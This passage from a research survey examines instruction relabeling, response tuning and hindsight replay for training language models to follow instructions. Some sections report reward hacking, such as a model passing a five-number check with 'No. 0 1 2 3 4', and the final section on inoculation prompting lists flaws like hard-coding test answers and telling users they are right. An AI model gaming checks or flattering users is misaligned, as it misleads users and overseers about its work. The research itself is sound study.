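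The full method beat all 14 datasets that Peng and colleagues compared it with. The best of those datasets scored 43.3 on checkable instructions, while Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 56.1. As with back-and-forth translation, this is good evidence for using web passages as source material but weak evidence for using them as answers.

Replacing the output can also make a correct label wrong. In the paper's worked example, the instruction asks for about 413 tokens because that was the length of the original passage. The answer in the training data has 644. Peng and colleagues present this answer as meeting the length requirement, but a model trained on many such pairs would learn to treat the number as a loose suggestion.

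### What the scores measure

Most of the evidence for backtranslation is win rates, which measure how often a judge prefers one model's response to another's. That preference depends on accuracy, detail, organization and tone as well as on whether the response follows the instruction. Human evaluators roughly agreed with GPT-4 about Humpback, so the preference was not just a quirk of GPT-4. But people also like well-organized answers, so their agreement doesn't show that Humpback was better at following instructions.

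A judge can also miss errors. Li and colleagues give an example of improved mathematical reasoning in which a man jogs twice around a three-mile course in 45 minutes. Humpback's training data led the model to use the correct distance of six miles, but the model then gave his average speed as 13.33 miles per hour instead of 8. Humpback also failed at some requests where compliance is easy to check, such as writing a sentence in which every word starts with Y.

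The results for rewriting depend on the evaluation method. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their comparison with GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and opponent, and with a statistical correction for response length. In the first evaluation, rewritten passages scored 90.2 percent, and answers that Llama-2-70B-chat wrote without the passages scored 87.6 percent. In the second, the scores were 17.9 and 17.8 percent. Pairs that were both filtered and rewritten scored 16.7 percent, the same as pairs that were only filtered, and users' shared conversations with ChatGPT scored highest, at 18.4 percent. They caution that the corrected score may favor models trained on GPT-4's outputs. When Claude 3 Opus was the judge, rewriting without filtering came first.

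A model's general quality can improve while it gets worse at following instructions. Two of the datasets in Peng and colleagues' comparison, LongWriter and Condor, raised Qwen3-8B's writing score, graded mostly by other models, from 32 to about 40, but lowered its score on checkable instructions from 31 to about 27. Neither dataset uses backtranslation, but the same could happen with any method whose main evidence is a win rate. A higher score also doesn't show that the generated instructions caused the improvement, because response tuning, which trains on good responses without the instructions, can produce gains too.

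## How much of the gain depends on matching instructions to outputs?

Each relabeled pair gives the model an output to imitate and an instruction that fits it. If the model follows instructions better after training on these pairs, either part could be responsible. Response tuning separates the two by training on outputs alone. If it produces most of the improvement, the gain from relabeled pairs doesn't show that they taught the model how instructions relate to outputs. The model may have learned that in pretraining, from sources such as question-and-answer threads, and only needed further training to make it respond with answers.

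### Training without instructions

A base model, which has been pretrained but not fine-tuned, often continues an instruction instead of answering it. After "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", it may write a request for a cake recipe. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two base models on LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen instruction-response pairs. They trained one copy of each model on the full pairs and another on the responses alone, with the instruction left blank. A judge model then compared the two copies' answers to new instructions, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50 percent would mean equal quality.

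The response-tuned copy of Llama-2-7B won 43.3 percent of these comparisons, while the untuned base model won 2.4 percent. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 43.7 and 4.7 percent.

Hewitt and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. The training format labeled the speakers "user" and "assistant", which could have cued the model to answer, but the win rate was still 41.8 percent with the labels "A" and "B". Also, 99 of the responses began by restating the instruction, so the model could still have seen some instructions paired with their responses. After GPT-4 rewrote those openings, response-tuned OLMo's win rate was still 43.3 percent, though it varied more between runs.

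### What the base model already knows

The researchers also tested what they call response ranking, which measures how often a model gives an instruction's real response a higher probability than the response to some other instruction. Guessing would be right half the time. The base Llama-2-7B was right 80.4 percent of the time, compared with 77.4 percent after instruction tuning. OLMo scored 74.5 percent before tuning and 74.3 percent after. The test probably understates how well the models can match responses to instructions, because long responses tend to have lower probabilities, so a short response to the wrong instruction can rank higher just because it is short.

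A model can rank responses well and still never produce one, since both probabilities may be tiny. Suppose that after the tiramisu request, a base model gives 99 percent of its probability to further requests, 0.8 percent to tiramisu recipes and 0.2 percent to cake recipes. Response tuning might then multiply the probability of anything that reads like an assistant's answer by the same factor w, whatever the instruction:

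p_new(y | x) ∝ w(y) × p_base(y | x).

With w = 1,000 for both kinds of recipe and 1 for further requests, the model writes a tiramisu recipe 73 percent of the time, a cake recipe 18 percent and another request 9 percent. The model now follows the instruction most of the time, but it has learned only to answer instead of writing another request. Tiramisu is still four times as likely as cake, as it was before tuning.

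This simplified account also predicts that matched pairs should matter most where the base model doesn't already favor responses that follow the instruction. For example, if the instruction asks for keywords separated by semicolons and the base model is equally likely to use commas, response tuning leaves those odds unchanged, but training on matched pairs could shift them.

Hewitt and colleagues built a reweighting of this kind by hand. At each step, they multiplied Llama-2-7B's next-token probabilities by factors from three rules:

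1. Ending the response becomes more likely as it gets longer.
2. Fifteen tokens change by fixed amounts. "I" becomes about 150 times less likely, for example, because base models often used it to begin a mistaken refusal.
3. Any token already in the response becomes less likely.

None of these rules depends on what the instruction asks for. (The published code seems to apply the third rule to the instruction's own words as well, but that only discourages repeating the question.) The adapted model won 24.4 percent of comparisons with the instruction-tuned one, far below the 50 percent that would make them evenly matched. Removing any one rule lowered its win rate to between 10.4 and 16.3 percent. The paper prints three answers, and the researchers consider only one, an explanation of kickball, really good.

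The third rule resembles a repetition penalty, a common setting for generating text. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, applied such a penalty and then always chose the most probable token. With no fine-tuning and no examples in its prompt, the base Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. Adding three example pairs to the prompt raised the score only to 7.00. A base model's apparent inability to follow instructions may therefore come partly from how researchers sample its text.

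*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reaches a compatible result by measuring the length of the shortest program that adapts a pretrained model to a task. Programs of a few kilobytes were enough for strong performance on tasks including instruction following, far less than it would take to describe how to answer every kind of request.

### Pairs from a single task

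Training on matched pairs can also improve behavior that the pairs contain no information about. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models on one narrow task at a time, such as writing a poem from its title. The table gives each model's percentage win rate against the instruction-tuned version of the same base model.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
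| LIMA responses without instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Math word problems and solutions | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Titles and poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Requests and Python code | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Dish names and recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Player ratings and chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

The model trained only on poems answered in prose when asked how US states got their names. The model trained on math problems wrote in the style of its training data when an instruction resembled those problems. It mostly answered other instructions normally, except that it ended with four hash signs and a number, as every solution in its training data did.

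Chess was the exception. Models trained on chess games answered almost everything with a game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest this is partly because games begin in so few ways. In terms of the formula, training may have raised the probability of a standard opening so much that no instruction could outweigh it.

A relabeled dataset covers more tasks than any of these, but the same problem applies. If a model trained on relabeled pairs gets better at a kind of request that none of the pairs contained, the pairs may only have made it more likely to answer.

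### Where the missing instructions matter

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, studied response tuning independently, using four newer base models and three datasets. Human raters judged the models' answers to 805 instructions. On average across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, they found 4.8 percent of answers unacceptable after training on instruction-response pairs and 10.5 percent after training on responses alone. Both rates are far below the 94 to 99 percent for the untuned models, but leaving out the instructions still more than doubled the failure rate.

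The researchers also broke complex instructions into separate requirements and measured how many each model met. In another experiment, they added 500 refusals of unsafe requests to 1,000 ordinary responses, again training with and without the instructions. The table gives both results as percentages for models trained on responses from the Alpaca dataset.

| Base model | Requirements met, untuned | Requirements met, responses only | Requirements met, pairs | Unsafe requests refused, responses only | Unsafe requests refused, pairs |
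| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 69 | 77 | 62 | 91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28 | 74 | 79 | 88 | 92 |
| Mistral-7B | 34 | 71 | 75 | 49 | 89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21 | 60 | 68 | 45 | 90 |

Response tuning produced 80 to 90 percent of the improvement in requirements met. The rest came from details that are easy to miss when judging overall quality. For example, one instruction was to write exam questions, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons. The response-tuned Llama put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas, while the model trained on instruction-response pairs followed the format exactly.

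Refusals are a useful test because a model has to tell which instructions to refuse. The response-tuned Gemma-2-9B did this fairly well. On safe and unsafe requests designed to look alike, it refused 91 percent of the unsafe ones and 32 percent of the safe ones, compared with 93 and 28 percent for the model trained on instruction-response pairs. The refusals in its training data do contain some information about the missing instructions, since many mention what they are refusing, such as explaining how to commit a crime.

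An and colleagues conclude that refusal rates after response tuning approach those of models trained on pairs. When the ordinary responses came from Alpaca, Gemma-2-9B did come close, but the other three models fell short by 29 to 45 points. They suggest that the gap narrows with size, as it does from the smaller Gemma model to the larger. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-7B is nearly three times as large as Gemma-2-2B and did almost as badly. The dataset also mattered. When the ordinary responses came from LIMA, the response-tuned Llama refused 85 percent of unsafe requests, compared with 77 percent for the one trained on pairs.

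The first study's 43.3 percent win rate could hide similar losses. A response-tuned model would score about that if it matched its rival on 87 percent of instructions and lost on all of the other 13 percent. If those 13 percent were the precise or unusual requests, pairing would be essential for them even though it added little on average. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on averages. Selecting better training data improved scores for knowledge and answer quality, but not compliance with requirements that a program can check.

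### Instructions hidden in pretraining

These results would be less surprising if the base models had already trained on instruction data, which developers increasingly include in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues chose OLMo because its developers had not deliberately included any, and An and colleagues also confirmed their main result on an OLMo model. But the pretraining data could still include ordinary web pages where one person asks a question and another answers it, and the models probably learned the link between instructions and responses from those pages.

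*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) reports that the Qwen-2.5 base models already follow instructions before tuning and the Gemma-2 base models do not. Response tuning worked on Gemma-2, so it doesn't require a base model that already follows instructions. But when the base model does follow them, as with Qwen-2.5, a high score after training on relabeled pairs is even weaker evidence that the pairs taught it to do so.

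### Web text in an assistant's style

Outputs still have to be suitable, even when the instructions contribute little. In *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, Xie, Syu and Lee (2024) cut 80,000 web articles in two, had GPT-4 Turbo write a new ending for each, and trained models to produce the ending from the beginning. The data contained no deliberate instructions, but Mistral-7B's MT-Bench score rose from 3.73 to 7.29, above the 6.84 of Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. Training on the original articles instead lowered the score from 3.73 to 3.57.

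Each ending still fits the text before it, so this isn't quite response tuning. An and colleagues removed that link by training Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 news excerpts that GPT-4o had rewritten in a friendly, conversational tone. The model then answered a wide range of instructions appropriately, in the concise style of the excerpts.

Humpback's generated instructions helped only after a curator had selected among the pairs. Both results suggest that the curator may have helped mainly by choosing passages that read like an assistant's answers. If so, training on those passages without their instructions might have produced much of the gain. Methods that have a model rewrite the passages may likewise help mainly by making them read like an assistant's answers.

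### Shuffled instructions

Researchers can also test the pairing by keeping the instructions and attaching them to the wrong outputs. This is a harsher test than leaving them out. If the pairing is random, a perfect imitator learns

p(y | x) = p(y),

which means that it ignores the instruction. Training with blank instructions doesn't teach this, because the data say nothing about what to do when an instruction is present. The model can fall back on what it learned in pretraining.

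Zhao and colleagues compared all of these conditions, though they put the examples in the prompt and did no training. The table gives MT-Bench scores for two base models with six examples.

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Answers only | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Each answer moved to the next question | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random answers from the same category | 4.63 | 5.49 |
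| Random answers from other categories | 1.50 | 4.36 |
| Correct pairs | 7.43 | 7.81 |

Examples containing only answers helped, correctly matched instruction-answer pairs helped more, and every kind of mismatch was worse than no examples. The benefit of correct pairing grew with the number of examples. With three examples, correct pairs beat answers alone by just 0.05 and 0.12 points.

The idea of scrambling examples came from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They found that random labels barely hurt performance on classification and multiple-choice tasks. In those tasks, a wrong label is still one of the allowed answers, so it shows the model what form an answer should take. A coding answer to a travel question doesn't show the model even the right form.

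Shuffling instructions can do harm, so it can exaggerate the value of correct ones. The earlier tests on website agents and robots used random or shuffled instructions, so part of the measured advantage of correct instructions may reflect this harm. By contrast, agents that learned from scratch to reach goals in simulation had no pretraining, so any link between their goals and their actions must have come from training.

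### Removing or scrambling the task description

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023), Kung and Peng removed only part of the instruction. They trained a model with 770 million parameters on 756 language tasks, each with a written definition and two worked examples, then tested it on 119 new tasks. In one version, they reduced the definition to a list of permitted labels for classification tasks and deleted it for most others. The model given this version did almost as well as the one given full definitions.

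Much of the gain on classification came from learning to give a permitted answer. With one training example per task, the share of answers in the right format rose from 27 to 97 percent and accuracy rose from 13 to 43 percent, about the same as the 42.6 percent expected from choosing a permitted label at random. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52 percent, so the model had learned more than the format.

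The inputs still matched the outputs in this experiment, and the worked examples could reveal the task without a definition. The result therefore shows that the definitions were largely redundant, not that models can't use them. Alpaca, which had already been trained on varied instructions, did use them. Its score on open-ended tasks, measured without further training, fell from 44.4 to 34.8 when the definitions were removed.

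In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) scrambled instructions more thoroughly. In their most extreme test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B with the words of every instruction shuffled. It scored 62.3 percent on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 60.9 percent after training on the original instructions. But the untuned model scored higher than both, at 65.8 percent, so the test could hardly show what good instructions add. The scrambled instructions also kept all their words, which are often enough to identify the task.

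Experiments on written reasoning suggest that harder tests would reveal more of the effect of matching. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) trained models on reasoning steps unrelated to their problems, and performance was largely comparable to training on correct steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) swapped the steps between grade-school math problems. Compared with training on the correct steps, accuracy fell sharply as the problems required more operations. Instructions with many requirements might show a similar pattern, though neither experiment tested this.

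### The missing control

None of these studies trained copies of one model on the same outputs, giving one copy relabeled instructions, another shuffled instructions and a third no instructions, and then measured exact compliance. Humpback's selected pairs would be suitable data, and each copy should train for the same number of steps. The experiment should include a base model pretrained without deliberately added instruction data as well as a recent one, since the studies of response tuning used base models from 2023 and 2024.

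The most informative comparison is between the copy of the model trained with relabeled instructions and the copy trained without instructions. If both follow instructions equally well, the relabeled instructions added nothing to what the outputs taught. The copy trained with shuffled instructions would show whether wrong instructions do harm. Swapping instructions only between passages on similar topics would make that test less extreme.

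The test should include each question several times with one requirement changed, such as an answer in two, three or five sentences, and a program should count the sentences. A model that always wrote three sentences would meet the requirement only a third of the time, however good its answers were. The test would also have to be fairly large. With 2,000 independent checks per copy and compliance near 75 percent, the standard error of the difference between two copies would be about 1.4 points, small enough to detect most gaps in the range of 4 to 8 points that An and colleagues found.

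## Does relabeling teach a model to meet exact requirements?

Requirements about length, format or keywords test instruction following more directly than general chat quality does, because a program can check them, for example by counting sentences. A judge comparing two answers may prefer the better-written one even if it ignores part of the instruction. These requirements also suit relabeling well, because the program that checks a requirement can also write the label.

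Two benchmarks of this kind appear often in the research. IFEval has 541 prompts with 25 kinds of checkable requirement, such as a word count. IFBench has 294 prompts with 58 newer kinds, chosen to test whether a model can meet requirements it was not trained on.

The programs in these benchmarks check only the requirement, so a poor answer can pass. In an example from *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in its answer to a question. It wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. Judge models gave this answer 2 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same question without the requirement.

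Training can make the problem worse. When Yoon and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward five small models for passing such checks, average compliance on IFBench rose from 27 to 45 percent, but answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. They explain this with Bayes' rule. For a request x, a requirement c and a response y,

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(y | x) × p(c | x, y).

The factor p(c | x, y) is the chance that the response meets the requirement, and p(y | x) measures how natural the response is as an answer to the request alone. A reward for passing the check depends only on p(c | x, y). Perfect imitation of exactly labeled data accounts for both factors, so in principle it has an advantage over that reward.

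### Two instructions for twelve tasks

Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, was by their account the first method to apply hindsight relabeling to language models. It is now mainly of historical interest. Each round works as follows:

1. The model answers questions from a training set, with enough randomness to vary its answers.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known solution. Correct answers get the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem", and the others get "Generate a wrong answer to this problem".
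3. The model trains to produce each answer from the question and the new instruction. Sometimes it receives the beginning of the answer as well and trains only on the rest.
4. An additional contrastive loss makes each answer more likely under its own prompt than under the other prompts in the batch.

For output oᵢ, question qᵢ and instruction pᵢ, the contrastive loss is

L = −Σᵢ log [P(oᵢ | qᵢ, pᵢ) / Σₖ P(oᵢ | qₖ, pₖ)].

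This loss is meant to stop the model from giving the same output under different instructions. But the prompts in a batch mostly differ in their questions as well as their instructions, so the model could lower the loss just by matching answers to questions. The researchers tested the effect of removing several other parts of the method, but they never removed this loss, so its effect is unknown.

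Zhang, Liu and colleagues used 12 reasoning tasks from BigBench, a large collection of tests for language models. Training raised average accuracy from 27 percent to 68 percent, compared with 56 percent for a version that imitated only the correct answers. Three tasks account for about three-quarters of that 12-point difference: two about people swapping balls and one about recognizing shapes from drawing commands. The researchers say the versions differed only in that the second discarded wrong answers, so keeping those answers and labeling them as wrong probably helped.

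The model must have learned to tell the two instructions apart, because imitating all its own answers regardless of the instruction would have left its accuracy about the same. But the instructions differ by only one word, and neither asks for a length, a format or a keyword. The results also don't include how often the model gave a wrong answer when told to give one.

Relabeling barely helped with sorting words alphabetically, the task closest to an exact requirement. Accuracy rose from 1.1 to 3.4 percent, no better than imitating only the correct answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on correctly sorted lists reached 24.7 percent. With a smaller model, relabeling lowered accuracy from 1.3 to 0.5 percent.

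The labels contained too little information for relabeling to do much better. If 1.1 percent of answers are correct, the instruction provides at most about 0.09 bits of information about each answer on average, because nearly every record has the same instruction. "Generate a wrong answer" does not identify which words are out of order. A label such as "list these words with 'costume' first" would contain much more information, but the relabeler could use only two sentences.

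### Feedback as an instruction

Another way to label an output is to rate it. In *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023), a training example contains two answers to one question, with "Bad" before the weaker answer and "Good" before the stronger one. The model learns to produce the answers but not the ratings, and users later prompt it with "Good". The ratings come from existing datasets of human preferences.

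Human raters preferred this model's summaries in 42 percent of comparisons with a model trained on one verdict and one answer at a time. They preferred the other model's in 30 percent and called the rest ties. Replacing "good" and "bad" with more descriptive feedback made little difference, and raters called 74 percent of those comparisons ties. Liu and colleagues also asked for a summary and then twice for a better one. Their model's summaries improved each time, while those from a model trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences did not. However, whether a summary is better is a matter of opinion, and the test closely resembled training, where a better answer often followed a worse one.

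Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, used written critiques as labels. A 7-billion-parameter model answered mathematics problems, GPT-5-nano critiqued the answers, and the model was trained to produce each answer from the problem and the critique of that answer. To test directly whether the critique affects the answer, the researchers then gave the trained model the same 500 problems with different target critiques.

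| Requested critique | Correct answers (percent) | Answers containing code (percent) | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entirely positive | 68.5 | 22.7 | 605 |
| Correct but verbose | 61.1 | 46.3 | 722 |
| Correct, with superfluous code | 53.9 | 74.3 | 659 |
| Entirely negative | 17.1 | 55.6 | 1,442 |

Before training, the model answered 63.8 percent correctly. An ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model stayed between 76 and 78 percent whichever critique it was told to earn, so training on critiques made the model much more sensitive to the requested critique. But the training did not give precise control. Asking for superfluous code lowered accuracy by almost 15 points compared with asking for the positive critique, even though both requests called for a correct answer.

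This sensitivity barely carried over to exact requirements. The IFEval score rose from 36.8 to 38.6 percent, then to 39.0 percent after further rounds in which the model aimed for praise and received new critiques. Reinforcement learning with numerical scores from GPT-5-nano reached 38.5 percent. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow incorrect ones.

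When the requested feedback included praise for being concise, answers became shorter over the rounds and training became unstable, so Luo and colleagues removed feedback about length. The formula may explain this, because each round of perfect imitation multiplies an answer's probability by the chance that it earns the requested feedback. If a critic calls 100-word answers concise twice as often as 200-word answers, every round doubles the odds of a 100-word answer relative to a 200-word one. An answer's chance of earning the exact label "under 200 words" is always 0 or 1, so a second perfect round would change nothing.

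### Adding requirements that a response already meets

Exact labels are easy to produce for existing answers. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models*, started with ordinary instructions and responses from four public datasets. They kept each response and added requirements to its instruction that the response already met. Their method has four steps:

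1. Llama3-70B-Instruct reads an instruction and its response and lists requirements that the response satisfies, such as a tone or a number of paragraphs.
2. The same model checks the list and removes any requirement that the response doesn't meet.
3. Programs add requirements that can be computed, including word counts, keywords and forbidden punctuation.
4. A random selection, usually of six to eight requirements, joins the original instruction.

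The resulting dataset, Crab, has 13,500 examples. The usual alternative is to write the requirements first and ask a strong model for a response, but strong models often fail to meet some of them. Requirements can also make the response worse. When Qi and colleagues had Llama3-70B-Instruct respond to 100 instructions with and without added requirements, GPT-4o gave top marks much less often to the responses written with requirements. Crab's responses avoid this drop in quality because models or people wrote them for instructions without the added requirements.

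Mistral-7B scored 54.5 percent on IFEval after training on Crab and ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and 46.3 percent after training on ShareGPT alone. Llama 3 8B scored 46.9 percent with both datasets and 30.3 percent with ShareGPT alone. The ShareGPT-only scores come from other papers, so differences in training may account for part of these gains. Mistral scored 53.9 percent, almost the same as with Crab, after training on Conifer, a dataset in which GPT-4 wrote the requirements before the responses.

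Qi and colleagues trained the model both to write responses from instructions and, for most of its time on Crab, to predict the requirements from the instruction and response. They then removed parts of the method one at a time. FollowBench, the other benchmark in the table, combines up to five requirements per prompt. All scores are percentages for Mistral-7B.

| Version | IFEval | FollowBench, 1–2 requirements | FollowBench, 3–5 requirements |
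| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 54.5 | 59.1 | 32.8 |
| Without predicting requirements | 52.1 | 56.2 | 33.5 |
| Without predicting responses | 53.9 | 57.1 | 32.1 |
| Without worked examples in the prompts | 53.6 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| Instruction backtranslation instead | 52.7 | 55.4 | 29.3 |

The most informative version is the one without response prediction, which lost only 0.6 points on IFEval although it was never trained to write a Crab response from its relabeled instruction. It learned to recognize which requirements a text met, and it learned to write responses from the ShareGPT conversations. Most of these differences are within the sampling error of about 2 points for 541 prompts, so they can't be used to rank the parts. But they are not evidence that imitating relabeled outputs was the main source of the gain.

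The model trained on Crab was weakest on style, where it did much worse than the one trained on Conifer. An accurate relabeler will write "in the style of Shakespeare" only if a response in the data sounds like Shakespeare. Qi and colleagues recommend combining their method with others for such requirements.

Labels can also be wrong even when a program writes them. Qi and colleagues found little noise in 50 examples they reviewed by hand, but their worked example pairs an ordinary English explanation of how to solve part of a Rubik's Cube with the requirement "Each word in the response must consist of at least 15 characters". Random selection might later leave this requirement out, but a model trained on it would learn to ignore requests about word length. The explanation also includes a move called "J", which does not exist in standard cube notation, and adding true requirements to the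 instruction does not correct errors like this in the answer.

### Deleting requirements that a response missed

In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) rewrite an instruction by deleting the requirements that the response missed, instead of adding ones it met. Their method, Hindsight instruction Replay, uses reinforcement learning, unlike the similarly named Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, which uses imitation.

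Suppose the instruction is "Describe Lisbon in exactly three sentences, mention the Tagus, and use no commas". The model writes:

> Lisbon is the capital of Portugal. It lies on the Tagus, near the Atlantic. Steep hills surround its center.

The response has three sentences and mentions the river, but it contains a comma, so it gets no reward under the original instruction. The method keeps that example and adds a copy of the response paired with a shorter instruction that it satisfies.

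| Instruction stored with the response | Requirements met | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three sentences, mention the Tagus, no commas | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| Three sentences, mention the Tagus | 2 of 2 | 1 |

A common alternative is to reward the share of requirements met, which would be two-thirds here. A response with four sentences and no commas would also get two-thirds if it mentioned the river, even though it fails a different requirement. The shortened instructions for the two responses differ, so they preserve which requirements each response met.

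Rewarding only complete success avoids this ambiguity but leaves few successes to learn from. The training instructions had about seven requirements each. If a model met each requirement 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all seven in only 8 percent of attempts. Six attempts at the same instruction would all fail about 60 percent of the time.

The model attempts each instruction six times, and the method replays two of the failures. It chooses them by a score equal to the model's uncertainty while writing the response plus λ times the share of requirements met. The weight λ starts at 2 and grows by 5 percent per training step, reaching about 23 after 50 steps, so the selection shifts from favoring varied responses to favoring near misses. Programs check requirements such as length, and another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, judges requirements such as style.

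The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model met every requirement. "Random replay" is the same method with the failures chosen at random.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Reward for complete success | Reward per requirement | Random replay | Hindsight instruction Replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B, IFBench | 23.8 | 25.3 | 26.6 | 28.2 | 30.4 |
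| Llama-3.2-3B, IFEval | 71.2 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 79.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFBench | 26.2 | 31.1 | 31.6 | 33.7 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 72.6 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, IFBench | 29.9 | 34.1 | 36.9 | 38.8 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, IFEval | 83.4 | 85.0 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 86.3 |

Some of these gains are small, but they are consistent. Across three models and seven benchmarks, the full method beat the reward per requirement in all 21 comparisons, and random replay did so in 20. On IFBench, random replay produced about half the full method's advantage, so replaying failures helped even without careful selection. The IFBench results also suggest that the models could meet unfamiliar kinds of requirement, though even the best model failed on most prompts.

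The results on the other benchmarks are somewhat harder to interpret because DeepSeek-V3.1 judged responses in both training and evaluation, so the models may have learned to write responses that it scores highly. The researchers also didn't measure whether answers to the underlying requests got worse, as the answers from Yoon and colleagues' models did. Scores on three general reasoning benchmarks stayed about the same, but that doesn't rule out evasive answers that pass the checks.

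### The same response under two instructions

In the Lisbon example, the same response earns a reward under the shorter instruction and none under the original. Suppose all six attempts failed and the two replayed copies each earned 1. The average reward over the eight records is 0.25. If training subtracts that average from each reward, it raises the response's probability under the shorter instruction with a weight of 0.75 and lowers it under the original with a weight of 0.25.

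The two records differ only in the words "no commas". The topic, the other requirements and the response are identical. If the model's responses did not depend on those words, the two changes would partly cancel, so the model can make both in full only by responding differently when the words are present. The contrastive loss of Hindsight Instruction Relabeling does not force the model to use the wording in this way, because the questions usually differ too.

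Zhang, Yao and colleagues express this part of the objective as

α π(y | q′) − β π(y | q),

where y is the replayed response, q the original instruction, q′ the shortened one, and α and β positive weights that depend on the rewards. They call it a preference between instructions, in addition to the usual preference between responses. They also show two examples in which the trained model gave more attention to the words of a requirement, such as "capital letters". Two examples are only an illustration, though, and the weight a network gives to a word doesn't establish how that word affected the output.

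Other methods use a similar contrast. AgentHER, for example, compares an attempt's new and original instructions. *RELACE* (2026) scores each action of a language-model agent twice, once in its original context and once with the final outcome added as a target. The action is the same both times, so any change in its probability comes from the added target.

When the method deletes a requirement, it rewards a response that breaks it. This is harmless if the requirement was to avoid commas, since people can use commas unless told otherwise. But if the requirement was "stay polite", the method would reward a rude response to an ordinary request. If a response met none of the requirements, its new instruction would contain only the bare task, and the reward formula would give it full marks because there would be no requirements left to check. Favoring near misses makes this less likely later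 in training.

### Whether relabeling or reward produced the gain

Hindsight instruction Replay combines relabeling with other training signals, so its success doesn't show that imitation alone works. Like Hindsight Experience Replay, it keeps failed outputs under their original instructions, and it also learns from rewards for meeting the full instruction. On IFBench, rewarding complete success without replay raised Qwen2.5-7B from 26.2 to 31.1 percent. Adding replay raised the score another 4.7 points, but the model was also learning from its failures.

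No ablation separates these influences. The researchers varied which failures to replay and the starting value of λ, but they never removed the original failures or trained by imitation on the shortened instructions alone. Their supervised baseline scored 27.9 percent on IFBench with Qwen2.5-7B, but it was trained to imitate GPT-5's responses to the full instructions, so its score is weak evidence of how well imitating the model's own relabeled responses would work.

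Training three copies of the same model in different ways could settle the question. The first would learn to imitate the responses under their shortened instructions. The second would also learn to give those responses a lower probability under the original instructions. The third would train with the full method, including rewards for new attempts. Comparing the first two copies would show the effect of contrasting the instructions, and comparing the second and third would show what the rewards and new attempts added. Judges should also rate the quality of the answers, so that a reply like "No. 0 1 2 3 4," would not count as a success.

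## What does a model learn when the instruction is rewritten to request a flawed output?

Hindsight instruction Replay deletes the requirements that an output missed, whereas inoculation prompting adds a request for whatever is wrong with the output. Suppose a coding problem asks for a function that squares a number and shows one test, in which the input 3 should return 9. The recorded solution always returns 9, so it passes the test but fails on other numbers. The developer keeps this solution, adds a request for code that works only on the test shown, and trains the model on the new pair. Users later give the model problems without the added request.

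Rewriting an instruction to request a flawed output is meant to stop the model from producing the flaw when it isn't requested, whereas most relabeling is meant to make a model produce an output on request. For example, a model trained on hard-coded answers might learn to hard-code only when asked, in which case the flaw should fade once the request is gone, or to hard-code whatever the prompt, in which case it should persist. The model could also treat the added words as a cue, so that the flaw depends on their presence but not on their meaning.

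When every training prompt contains the request, the formula for a perfect imitator is undefined for prompts without it, so which of these happens depends on how the network generalizes.

### The two founding studies

Two teams tested the idea at the same time and published it under the same name in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small open models on four datasets that each taught a useful skill together with a flaw.

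| Skill | Flaw | Model | Example of an added request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing Python | Hard-coding the answer to one test | Qwen-2-7B base | Write code that passes only the test shown |
| Rating restaurant reviews | Giving high ratings to any review that mentions ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Rate reviews that mention ambiance higher |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Telling users that they are right | Gemma 2B Instruct | Behave as if the user's solution is correct |
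| Replying persuasively on Reddit | Abusing the other person | Qwen-2-7B base | Write a mean and disrespectful reply |

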